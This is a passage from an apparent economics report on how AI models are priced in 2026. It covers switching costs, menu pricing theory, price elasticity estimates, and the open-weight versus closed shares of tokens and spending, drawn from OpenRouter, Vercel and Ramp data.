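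Switching costs include rewriting prompts, adapting software and testing the results. In late 2025, Li and colleagues found that an average of 12.2 hosts per model accepted requests in OpenAI's format but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's, so software written for Anthropic's format could be used with fewer hosts without changes. Most of the switching cost is paid once, so it is lower per task for a firm with more tasks. Frequent new releases leave less time to recover it. But a customer also has to retest when its current seller replaces a model, and switching sellers then costs little extra.

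The example session costs $3.00 on Opus 5.5 and about $1.65 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference of $1.35. Suppose, using invented success rates, that Opus completes 90% of tasks and Kimi 85%, that each failure costs $20 of staff time, and that switching costs $20,000. Opus's higher success rate is then worth $1.00 per task. For a firm with 50,000 tasks, switching adds $0.40 per task, so the firm should pay up to $1.40 more per task for Opus and should just about stay with it. For a firm with 500,000 tasks, switching adds only $0.04 per task, which lowers the limit to $1.04, so the firm should move to Kimi.

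The closed seller can sometimes charge more than a well-informed buyer would pay. Firms that have never tested an open-weight model may overestimate the difference in quality. Others may prohibit the use of a particular developer's models, which removes the alternative. Hosts of open-weight models can also raise their prices when they are busy, and the closed seller can then raise its price by the same amount.

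Cheap checking has the opposite effect. If automated tests costing 10 cents catch every failure, the firm can try Kimi first and send only the failed 15% of tasks to Opus. The average bill is $1.65 + $0.10 + 15% of $3.00, or $2.20. To keep all the work, Opus would have to cost less than about $2.06 per session. This strategy depends on the quality of the checks. On hard maths questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that using a large model alone often beat trying a small one first, even when an error cost only $0.10. The result reversed when they used Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, because its confidence better predicted whether it was right.

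The alternative can also be another closed model. Anthropic charged businesses nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI did in 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Ara Kharazian, chief economist of the spending platform Ramp, said this suggested some pricing power but "that edge is wearing down".

A rival can lower the premium without winning any customers if the seller believes that its customers might leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices had anchored Chinese API prices since early 2025, even for users who never switched to DeepSeek. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample. In its market model, that change raises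 the share of buyers who would choose the open-weight option from 19% to 39%.

### Why sellers offer menus

The largest premium is different for every buyer, and sellers can't see what each buyer's work is worth. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, analyse how a seller with no rivals should respond. Their buyer has many tasks of different value. More tokens improve the result on each task, but every extra token helps less than the one before. A single number, θ, then sums up the buyer's overall need for AI:

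θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) di)^(1−σ)

Here wᵢ is the value of task i, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when extra tokens lose their value more slowly. The buyer's benefit is θ times the overall quality the tokens produce, so the seller doesn't need to know about individual tasks. It can offer a menu of token budgets, and buyers reveal their need by what they choose.

Suppose tokens cost the seller $0.50 per million, quality grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and buyers' needs, θ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In suitable units, the most profitable menu sells the buyer with the greatest need (θ = 1) 1 billion tokens for $750, or $0.75 per million. A buyer with θ = 0.75 gets 250 million tokens for about $313, or $1.25 per million. Buyers with θ below 0.5 get nothing.

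The seller deliberately limits the smaller plan. Its buyer would use about 560 million tokens if they were priced at cost, but a plan that large would also attract the buyer who needs the most tokens, who would then pay less. The discount for large customers and the poor terms for smaller ones are both meant to stop big buyers from choosing small plans.

The same theory explains separate rates for input and output. The seller can charge a fee for each budget and let the buyer spend the budget at rates that match the cost of each kind of token. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, it uses up five times as much of the budget, so buyers choose the cheapest mix without supervision. Offering several model sizes makes sense for a related reason: extra tokens from a small model eventually add very little, so a larger model is worth its higher cost on valuable tasks.

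*How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview-style summary from the Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, lists the contracts that follow from the theory. Buyers might pay for a fixed amount of credit, combine a subscription fee with a price per token, or promise a minimum spend in return for lower token prices. Anthropic's multi-year deals for large customers exchange a minimum spend for lower prices.

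The article is less convincing about API prices. It says developers pay a simple price per token with no volume discounts, and infers that sellers are putting growth ahead of profit. In the theory, a seller that wanted to maximise total value would price tokens at marginal cost. Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 is hard to reconcile with that, and the company also negotiates private discounts. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) shows that a flat rate can also be the most profitable choice. It models buyers who differ in how much they will pay, how many tasks they have and how much they dislike waiting. Less patient buyers choose faster hardware, and within each speed the most profitable price per task doesn't depend on volume. Using figures for two generations of Nvidia chips, the paper calculates that offering two speeds earns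 26 to 66% more profit than offering the best single speed.

Bergemann and colleagues also add an open-weight rival whose hosts sell at marginal cost. Buyers with little need use only the open-weight model. Buyers with moderate need stay with the closed seller, but only because it sells them enough that they have no reason to buy open-weight tokens as well. Buyers with the greatest need use as much of the closed model as they would if the rival didn't exist. Competition should therefore improve terms most for buyers in the middle, but the largest buyers should also pay less, because the seller has to keep them from switching to the improved middle plans.

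The result assumes that fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) does not improve the open-weight model. That is a strange assumption, because being able to adapt the weights is one of the main reasons to use such a model. A buyer who gains a lot from fine-tuning might choose the open-weight model even if their need for AI is great.

### Flat subscriptions and heavy users

The economist Michael Grubb argued in a 2009 article about mobile-phone plans that a flat monthly fee can attract overconfident customers, who underestimate how much their use will vary. The most profitable plan for these customers therefore has a generous allowance and expensive extra units.

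Suppose a customer expects to use $100 of tokens at API prices every month. A $100 plan that covers $120 of tokens, with anything extra at API prices, looks like a good deal. But the customer actually uses $20 in half the months and $300 in the others. Paying by the token would average $160 a month, while the plan would average $190.

Heavy users make an unlimited subscription unworkable. If serving tokens costs 15% of their list price, a $100 subscriber who uses $50 of tokens costs the seller $7.50. One who leaves agents running overnight and uses $3,000 of tokens costs $450, and the $350 loss wipes out the profit from nearly four light users. Extra use is free to subscribers, so they gain from running even tasks worth a few cents. Raising the fee makes the problem worse because light users leave first. A usage limit solves it more directly, and GitHub tightened its limits in April 2026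 for this reason.

Limits and unused allowances don't prove that subscribers misjudge their use, because Bergemann and colleagues' theory, in which buyers predict their needs perfectly, also leads to capped budgets. Data on subscribers' expected and actual use would help to separate the two explanations.

### A pricing game fitted to OpenRouter data

In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, Guo, Bai and Jin (2025) tried to turn theory into a tool for choosing prices. In their game, one seller sets its price first, and then applications divide their tokens among the available models. Each application weighs price, delay and congestion against how much it values each model. Guo and colleagues prove that each set of prices leads to exactly one stable division, so they can use observed traffic to estimate how much users care about each factor.

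One study used about three months of 2025 data on the 20 most popular models and 20 applications on OpenRouter. In the coding market, its fitted game explained about 90% of the variation in traffic (R² = 0.898). The game fitted worse without the perceived value of each model, which is evidence that users choose on more than price and speed. The study's method took one to five seconds to find prices that earned 95 to 98.5% of the highest possible profit.

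That "profit" is price multiplied by tokens sold, without subtracting the cost of serving them, so the method will tend to recommend prices that are too low. The highest possible profit is also only the highest within the game, and nobody tested the prices on real customers. In the game, rivals never respond to a price change, although OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models on 22 September 2026. Total demand is fixed, so a price cut can only take customers from others. The game uses only input prices, which leave out much of an agent's bill.

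Guo and colleagues' measure of congestion is also odd. They estimate a model's capacity by dividing its traffic by its speed, then divide traffic by capacity to get congestion. The result is just the model's speed, so faster models count as more congested. The fit is decent evidence that perceived quality matters, but a seller shouldn't set prices this way.

### Why developers give weights away

A developer that publishes its weights lets other hosts compete with it without paying for training. If competition pushes the price of tokens close to the cost of serving them, token sales alone can't pay for training the model, so the developer needs another reason to publish.

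Some sellers make money from services around the model. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. By August 2026, other people had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen, and anyone who runs one is a potential customer for Alibaba's cloud.

Publishing a model's weights can also hurt rivals, because a better open-weight model narrows the gap in success rates and so lowers the premium that every closed seller can charge. When tokens get cheaper, a company that depends on selling them loses a lot, but one that earns its money from cloud computing or advertising may lose little. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) cites research that treats openness as a competitive choice, made to cut costs or enter markets where buyers care about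 price.

Xu and colleagues model how a developer should set its fee and degree of openness when customers get better at using its model with experience. If customers learn little, keeping them is too expensive, so the developer opens everything, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave. If they learn more, it keeps the fee high but restricts openness, because published tools also make it easier to move to a rival. If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee and opens up more, since their experience with the model is enough to keep them. A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire if it makes customers impossible to keep, because the developer then has no reason to offer the low fee. This result weakens or disappears when customers can take their know-how to another model, so its relevance to a particular firm depends on how much of that firm's experience would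 transfer.

Developers can also change whether they publish their weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in 2026. OpenAI kept its best models closed but published the weights of its smaller gpt-oss models in August 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares such releases to how older software companies adopted open source and found ways to profit from it. Weights already published stay available under their licence, but a buyer has no guarantee that the developer will publish the weights of the next version.

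### Charging for completed work

In September 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. "I would love to get us away from token-counting," she said, according to Roytburg.

If the example session costs $3.00 and succeeds 90% of the time, a fee of $3.33 for each success brings in the same revenue. With this fee, the seller bears the cost of failed attempts, which suits a buyer who can't judge success rates in advance. The fee also gives the seller a reason to use fewer tokens, whereas under token billing a seller earns more when a model reasons for longer. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a seller that chooses both the token price and the default amount of reasoning. The default affects only users who value the convenience of not changing it, but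 many probably do.

Customers paying by the token saved money as soon as they switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which cut the cost of the example session from $5.00 to $3.00. Customers paying a fixed fee per task would have had to wait for a new contract. A fee per result also makes it harder to compare sellers and easier for sellers to charge each buyer according to what the work is worth. The cost of getting the same task done with an open-weight model, including retries and checking, still limits the fee.

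The arrangement needs an agreed test of completion, so it suits software that has to pass a set of tests better than a strategy memo. Sellers would also have a reason to refuse difficult tasks or charge more for them.

### How firm the predictions are

The limit on a closed model's premium follows almost directly from arithmetic, and it applies to any buyer who knows the costs and is free to switch, whatever the state of the market. If open-weight models start to succeed more often on a buyer's tasks while closed models do not improve, the most that buyer should pay for a closed model falls. The theory also makes fairly firm predictions about how prices are structured: faster service should cost more, large customers should pay less per token, and sellers should put limits on unlimited plans once agents use them.

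Prices for closed models depend on quality differences between models, which can grow or shrink. A seller can charge more for a new model that succeeds on tasks other models fail, and Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. The theory therefore doesn't imply that frontier tokens will keep getting cheaper, even if tokens at older levels of capability do.

Predictions about open-weight prices depend on how much spare capacity hosts have. Hosts with idle chips can sell below average cost for a while, so buyers planning several years ahead can't count on those prices lasting. In a shortage, even hosts serving the same model can charge well above cost, because a host whose machines are full gains nothing by undercutting the others.

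## Statistical estimates of how buyers respond to price

Theory puts a limit on what a buyer should pay for a closed model, but it doesn't predict how many buyers will act on a price difference. Economists estimate buyers' response from usage data as a price elasticity, the percentage change in tokens bought for a 1% change in price. The elasticities below give the increase in use for a 1% price cut, so 0.5 means use rises by 0.5%.

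### When a price cut raises the bill

If the elasticity is the same at every price, use grows by a factor of (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity. The table applies this formula to buyers who spend $10,000 a month before a price cut. The larger cut is realistic, since OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026.

| Elasticity | Tokens after a 50% cut | Spending after a 50% cut | Tokens after an 80% cut | Spending after an 80% cut |
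|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | $7,100 | 2.2 times | $4,500 |
| 1 | 2 times | $10,000 | 5 times | $10,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | $14,100 | 11.2 times | $22,400 |

The last row shows the Jevons effect, in which a fall in price raises total spending. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If the price of tokens falls because each one needs less computing, an elasticity above one means total computing rises too. If a seller instead lowers its price by accepting less profit, each token needs as much computing as before, so any extra use increases total computing.

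### Comparing different models

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, compared the use and price of models across more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Models for which customers paid 10% less on average, after caching, had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07.

This comparison doesn't show what would happen if a seller cut its price, because it doesn't hold quality fixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 55 times as much per token as IBM's small Granite 4.0 Micro and handled more than 8,000 times as many tokens. Sonnet was popular because it was much better, and Anthropic could charge more for the same reason. Economists call this problem price endogeneity. Prices respond to quality and demand, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of price on usage. Here it makes buyers look much less sensitive to price than they are.

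Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is inelastic, and they see some evidence of a Jevons effect in the heavy use of cheap models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their comparison can't support either conclusion, and they say that they don't formally analyse causes or the Jevons effect. Some of the cheapest models on their chart had hardly any users.

### Comparing hosts of one model

Demirer and colleagues removed much of the problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. They collected OpenRouter's public figures on each host's price, speed and daily tokens from April 2025, for a total of 32,539 observations. This comparison does not work for closed models, because their few sellers nearly all charge the same price.

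The estimated elasticity rose as the comparison became stricter. Controlling only for the date gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing each model only with itself raised it to 1.08, which suggests that differences in quality had hidden about half of the response. The strictest version also removed the effects of anything that affected a whole model on a given day, such as a burst of publicity, and of lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation. It used only changes in each host's price relative to other hosts of the same model, and the elasticity was 1.11.

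Even this design leaves some sources of error. A host may raise its price when its machines fill up, in which case heavy use causes the high price. Another may cut its price in the same week it improves its service. OpenRouter's software also picks a host, partly by price, for customers who don't choose one, so some of the measured price sensitivity comes from the software rather than from buyers. The regressions also use the list price for input, which is a poor measure of the bill for an agent that mostly rereads cached text.

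Demirer and colleagues call these estimates preliminary. They published a shorter version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and none of the four findings in its abstract concerns elasticity.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, repeated the regressions with OpenRouter's records, which they used under licence. The first two results changed little, at 0.45 and 1.17. In the strictest version the response disappeared, and hosts with higher prices sold slightly more tokens, though the difference was well within chance. The licensed records are more complete, since the public pages show tokens only for each model's ten largest hosts, but the sample probably also covers a longer period. The elasticity "just above one" is therefore fragile, and the estimate meant to be the most credible failed to replicate.

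Borri and colleagues also used these records to measure the price per token that customers actually paid, which fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. It fell by about 30% over the same months of 2025 for which Demirer and colleagues, who could only see list prices, had reported a roughly constant average price.

### From one host to the whole market

The price elasticity for one model at one host includes the effect of every customer who switches from another host. Suppose three hosts each sell 100 billion tokens of the same model a week. One cuts its price by 10%, and its weekly sales rise to 111 billion. Of the extra 11 billion tokens, 8 billion come from the other two hosts, 2 billion from customers of other models, and 1 billion from new use.

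The host's elasticity is about 1.1. If all three hosts cut their prices together, customers have no reason to switch between them, so each host's sales rise by only 3 billion and the elasticity is 0.3. If every model became 10% cheaper, the extra sales would come only from new use, and the elasticity would be 0.1. The split is invented, but in general elasticity falls as more sellers cut their prices, because extra customers have fewer places to come from. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their estimate of 1.11 as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect in the market as a whole, even though it is above one.

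An elasticity of 1.1 is also surprisingly low for hosts selling identical weights, because under Bertrand competition nearly all customers would choose the cheapest host. Differences in speed and reliability probably explain part of the gap, and many buyers may not compare prices every day, but measurement error may also have lowered the estimate.

### Estimates that include closed models

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates demand for open-weight and closed models together, using 261 model versions sold on OpenRouter. It compares versions of similar measured capability, speed and context length, and finds an elasticity of about 0.7.

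Economists would normally look for an event that changed prices without changing quality. The study tried DeepSeek's release of very cheap models in January 2025, but other sellers barely changed their list prices. The same calculation gave similar answers for every eight-week window in the data, including windows when nothing special had happened, because the method was simply comparing expensive models with cheap ones. Sellers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, so researchers have few events like OpenAI's July price cut to Luna to study.

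The study treats an elasticity of 0.7 as probably too low. A seller facing that elasticity could raise its price by 10%, sell about 6% fewer tokens and still take in more money, while spending less on computing. The study therefore adds two other estimates. The first uses closed models whose list price changed, and allows for customers taking weeks to react. The second infers elasticity from profit margins. A seller that prices to maximise profit earns a gross margin of roughly one divided by the elasticity, so a typical margin of 73% implies an elasticity of about 1.4. If the seller also considers competition among its own models, the same margin implies a higher elasticity, about 1.9.

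| Comparison | Elasticity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, quality not held fixed (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.07 | – |
| Hosts of one model, strictest version (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | 0.68 to 1.54 |
| The same regression on licensed records (Borri and colleagues) | –0.28 | –0.97 to 0.41 |
| Versions of similar capability (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | about 0.7 | 0.32 to 1.07 |
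| Changes in a closed model's own list price (same study) | 0.87 | 0.36 to 1.49 |
| Implied by sellers' margins (same study) | 1.4 to 1.9 | – |

The ranges in the second and third rows are calculated from the published standard errors and t-statistics. They don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two studies.

This uncertainty affects how much cheaper an open-weight model must be to compete with a closed one. The study also estimates how strongly buyers favour capability. Given that estimate and the recent capability gap of 0.39 standard deviations, and other things being equal, an elasticity of 0.7 means that the best open-weight model would have to be nearly five times cheaper than the frontier model to win as many tokens. At an elasticity of 2, it would have to be only 1.7 times cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro's list price in October was half that of Claude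 Opus 5.5, which would be enough at an elasticity of 2 but far from enough at 0.7.

### Why short-run estimates do not settle the long run

Buyers take time to respond to prices. The depreciation study estimates that customers complete about a third of their eventual move between models within three weeks and about two thirds within two months. Estimates from day-to-day price differences capture customers who use software that can redirect their requests immediately, but miss most others.

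New uses take even longer. Before a firm can use cheaper tokens to have a model read every customer complaint, it has to notice the lower price, build the software and find the budget. Demirer and colleagues accept that demand could respond much more strongly over several years.

Market growth is consistent with a long-run elasticity of at least one but can't prove it. According to the depreciation study, OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, which is nearly 14 doublings. Over the same period, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, or nearly five halvings in total. At an elasticity of one, use doubles each time the price halves, so falling prices would have to account for about five of the 14 doublings for the long-run elasticity to reach one.

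That is plausible, but the other causes of growth were very large. Models became able to do work that no earlier model could do at any price, agents began rereading long conversations, and OpenRouter won customers who had bought tokens elsewhere. The choice of price measure also matters, because average list prices, weighted by use and not adjusted for quality, fell by only 17% a year, less than one halving over the whole period. Nobody has separated these causes, so the claim that cheaper tokens will raise total spending remains a reasonable guess.

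### Who loses users when a new model arrives

Model launches show which products buyers treat as alternatives. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use of competing models on OpenRouter around three launches in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues extended the method to more models, tracking use for 20 days before and after each launch.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Google's launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash that month seems to have expanded the market, since its use grew quickly while no comparable model lost traffic. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, where most popular models at the time came from OpenAI, the share of firms using the two leading older models dropped sharply after GPT-4o arrived.

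The launch closest to a price experiment was that of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. The model was cheap, and free inside the coding tool Roo Code, and it gained a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week. Claude 4 Sonnet and the other leading models kept growing as before, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok expanded the market. But OpenRouter's figures don't cover coding through subscriptions or direct purchases from developers, so some of the new traffic may have come from people who had been using those options.

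MIT FutureTech's workshop summary *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports the same pattern from later work by Fradkin and coauthors. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, for example, most of the demand for it didn't come from existing Gemini users.

The depreciation study seems to contradict this, since it attributes four fifths of the market share that a frontier model loses in its first year to newer models from rival developers. The developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. A model can lose share without losing customers, though, if the market grows. The typical frontier model still on sale after a year had lost about nine tenths of its share, but its revenue on OpenRouter was only 8% lower, because the market's revenue had grown twelvefold.

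Rival launches also had little effect on existing models' shares in the short run. An existing model's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, compared with about 21% in the rare four-week periods without such a launch. So existing customers mostly stay or move to the same developer's next model, while new spending goes to the newest models. A seller of an open-weight model probably has a better chance of winning a firm's next project than its current one.

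### How many models one firm uses

In Azure records studied by Demirer and colleagues, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model, and the study suggests they were only experimenting with the others. At least three quarters of all firms therefore relied on one model for nearly everything. However, Azure offered a limited range of models, and a firm that used one model there and bought Claude from another company would be counted as using only one.

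In April 2026, only 36% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the month, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one. Fradkin found in OpenRouter data that the coding tools Cline and Roo Code and the chat programs SillyTavern and Shapes Inc each used a mix of models, but tools such as Cline let each user choose. The average OpenRouter account in the records studied by Borri and colleagues had used more than five models, but an account can try five models over two years while using one at a time.

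An elasticity measured across all of a model's customers is hard to apply to a particular firm. If a model has 1,000 customers of equal size and a 10% price cut brings in 70 more, its elasticity is about 0.7, even if none of the original customers buys more tokens. A firm that runs everything on one model tends to ignore price differences until they justify the cost of testing another model, and then it moves most of its work.

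Customers also abandon open-weight and closed models at about the same rate. Borri and colleagues found that 5.4% of accounts that tried a closed model were still using it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.8% for open-weight models. Some groups stay much longer. Aubakirova and colleagues report that about 40% of users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later. They attribute this to the model being the first to solve a problem those users had.

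### The savings buyers leave unclaimed

Open-weight models cost far less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, so buyers who stay with closed models appear to be wasting money. The licensed OpenRouter records allow a rough estimate of how much. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied the role of open-source models at about the same time as Demirer and colleagues.

In the week of 13 April 2026, closed models accounted for 51.6% of tokens and 84.7% of spending, so a closed token cost about five times as much as an open-weight one on average. If every closed token had cost the average open-weight price, customers would have spent 68% less.

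That is close to an upper limit because it assumes that the open-weight models would have done the same work with the same number of tokens, and that testing and switching cost nothing. In the earlier example of a firm choosing between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Kimi's extra failures used up about three quarters of the token savings, even before switching costs.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that, besides differences in quality that benchmarks miss, buyers may value open-weight models less for reasons such as weaker brands, privacy worries and thinner customer support. Only buyers influenced by these other reasons could be missing out on savings, and not all of them are, since good support is worth paying for.

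Buyers also pass up cheaper closed models. Fradkin noted that in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Programmers still used Sonnet more. They may have found it better in ways the test didn't measure, their tools may have worked better with it, or they may have stayed out of habit. Usage records don't distinguish these reasons, nor do they show whether a firm rejected an open-weight model after testing it or never tried one.

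## Usage and spending records of 2026

The most detailed records of how much use moved during 2026, and where it went, come from Vercel, OpenRouter and Ramp. Vercel and OpenRouter run gateways and count the tokens that pass through them, while Ramp tracks what US businesses pay. Gateways earn money from customers who use several models, so Vercel and OpenRouter have an interest in showing that switching is easy and common.

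### Open-weight models on Vercel's gateway

Vercel publishes a monthly index of traffic through its AI Gateway, covering the previous month. The first edition, *AI Gateway production index* (2026), used data from more than 200,000 teams. In April, Google handled 38% of the gateway's tokens, Anthropic 26% and OpenAI 13%. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May after its V4 models arrived, while its share of spending stayed near 1%.

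The table covers all open-weight models on the gateway. The April and June shares come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July shares from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August shares and the revised April figure come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that the newest index, presumably for September, had passed 70%.

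| Month (2026) | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Average closed price ÷ average open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% (later 13%) | under 4% | – |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| September | over 70% | – | – |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, or 0.25% of spending for each 1% of tokens. Closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, or 1.95% for each 1%. Spending per token was 7.8 times as high for closed models, which matches Vaughan-Nichols's calculation.

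The ratio does not measure the saving from switching, because much of the open-weight traffic ran on DeepSeek's very cheap models. According to Vercel, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the open-weight models that do most of the demanding agent work, cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Kimi K3's list price was only 40% below Claude Opus 5's. Vercel also values every request at list price, so the ratio ignores negotiated discounts.

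Vercel's figure for the open-weight share counts only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). This makes the share too low, because it leaves out customers who run Qwen or buy Kimi from a third-party host. Vercel also counted Kimi K3 from 16 July, 11 days before Moonshot published the weights, which makes the share too high for that period. April's figure changed from 11% to 13%, which suggests that Vercel later revised its data or method, and this could account for a little of the rise.

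Use of closed models also kept growing between April and July, even as their share of tokens fell. Multiplying Vercel's monthly growth rates gives a rise of about 2.5-fold in total tokens over that period, with open-weight tokens up about eightfold and closed tokens up about 77%. Closed tokens may have fallen in August, when their share dropped from 64% to 44%. They would have grown only if total traffic rose by more than 45%, which is possible given that it rose by 59% in July.

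These shares are unlikely to stay accurate for long. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports from Vercel's November data that a model's half-life on the gateway is six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

### Prices and adoption in Ramp's records

Ramp's effective price is the average its business customers pay per million tokens. Roytburg reports that it peaked at $1.15 in March and had fallen 41% to $0.68 by early September. (The article attributes a spike in Anthropic's price to the launch of Fable 5 in March, but Anthropic released that model on 9 June.) *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), published on 11 November, reports a further 21% fall in the average price over the latest month.

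Kharazian counts Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra as frontier models. Their share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, while their share of spending was 67.7% in September and rose to 69.5% in October. If usage here means tokens, frontier tokens cost Ramp's customers about 2.6 times as much on average as other tokens in September. This gap is much narrower than the one between closed and open-weight models on Vercel's gateway, because most of the cheaper tokens Ramp's customers used also came from closed models.

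In September, 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share rose 2.2 percentage points that month.

### Why the shares range from 3.6% to 78%

OpenRouter reports an even higher share for open-weight models, which handled 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November and 78% two weeks later, up from 31% at the start of December 2025. Closed models still took nearly three quarters of spending. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship*, a survey published in November 2025 by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, found that 70% of teams with AI products in use ran open-source models in some capacity.

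| What the figure measures | Source and date | Share for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% |
| Tokens | Kitson, from Vercel's data for August 2026 | 56% |
| Spending | OpenRouter, November 2026 | just over 25% |
| Spending at list prices | Kitson, from Vercel's data for August 2026 | 14% |
| AI teams using any | Tunguz, November 2025 | 70% |
| Large customers using any | Vercel, June 2026 | about 12% |
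| Businesses using any, including closed Chinese models | Roytburg, from Ramp's data, September 2026 | 3.6% |

These figures are more compatible than they seem, because a few heavy users can account for most of the tokens. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, and 10 of them run agents that account for 80% of all tokens. If those 10 firms send 70% of their tokens to open-weight models and no other firm uses such models, open-weight models process 56% of all tokens, but only 1% of firms use them.

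Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp customers. Firms in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026) reports a median monthly token bill of $2,246 and an average of $140,842, 63 times as much.

On Vercel's gateway, too, the average price per token fell far more than the typical customer's. The average fell by 13.6% in July and 23.2% in August. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in consecutive months, the median team's price fell by only 2.9% and 7.6%. In July, a quarter of teams cut their price per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more per token.

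Token counts also give agents a lot of weight. The example session from the price lists uses about 5.25 million tokens, about as many as 1,500 average human requests use on OpenRouter. In November agents produced 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54% of its spending and 21% of its requests. They paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens in the week of 9 November, against $0.41 for humans. In January agents had paid more than humans.

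Ramp's customers seem to use AI differently from OpenRouter's. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that businesses' token use, like their card spending, is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, so people probably direct most of this use. This does not quite contradict OpenRouter, which classifies accounts by how they behave and notes that a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" one. Still, if most firms had agents working around the clock, token use would vary much less over the week.

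Gateways and Ramp also have different customers. Gateways mainly attract software teams, which have already written their programs to allow changing models with one line of code. The largest teams, with more than 10 million requests a month, regularly used an average of 35 models in April. Ramp's customers include many kinds of firms but are not a representative sample of American businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's measure as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but the measure covers only firms that use Ramp.

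Companies can also define the open-weight share differently. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, compares only the open-weight and closed models it hosts itself. This excludes requests that its gateway passes to outside providers, and if most of them go to closed models, the comparison overstates the open-weight share.

### Cheaper models from the same developer

Data from both Ramp and Vercel provide strong evidence that buyers switch to cheaper models from the same developer. Between 1 August and early September, the effective price that Ramp's customers paid OpenAI fell by 38% to $0.48, and the price they paid Anthropic fell by 22% to $0.90. Customers leaving for an open-weight model can't easily explain these declines, because the prices are averages over tokens bought from each company, and a firm that moves its cheapest work elsewhere raises the average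 price of what it still buys.

List-price cuts explain part of the fall. Kharazian also told Roytburg that companies were setting defaults that steer employees from frontier models towards mid-tier ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet.

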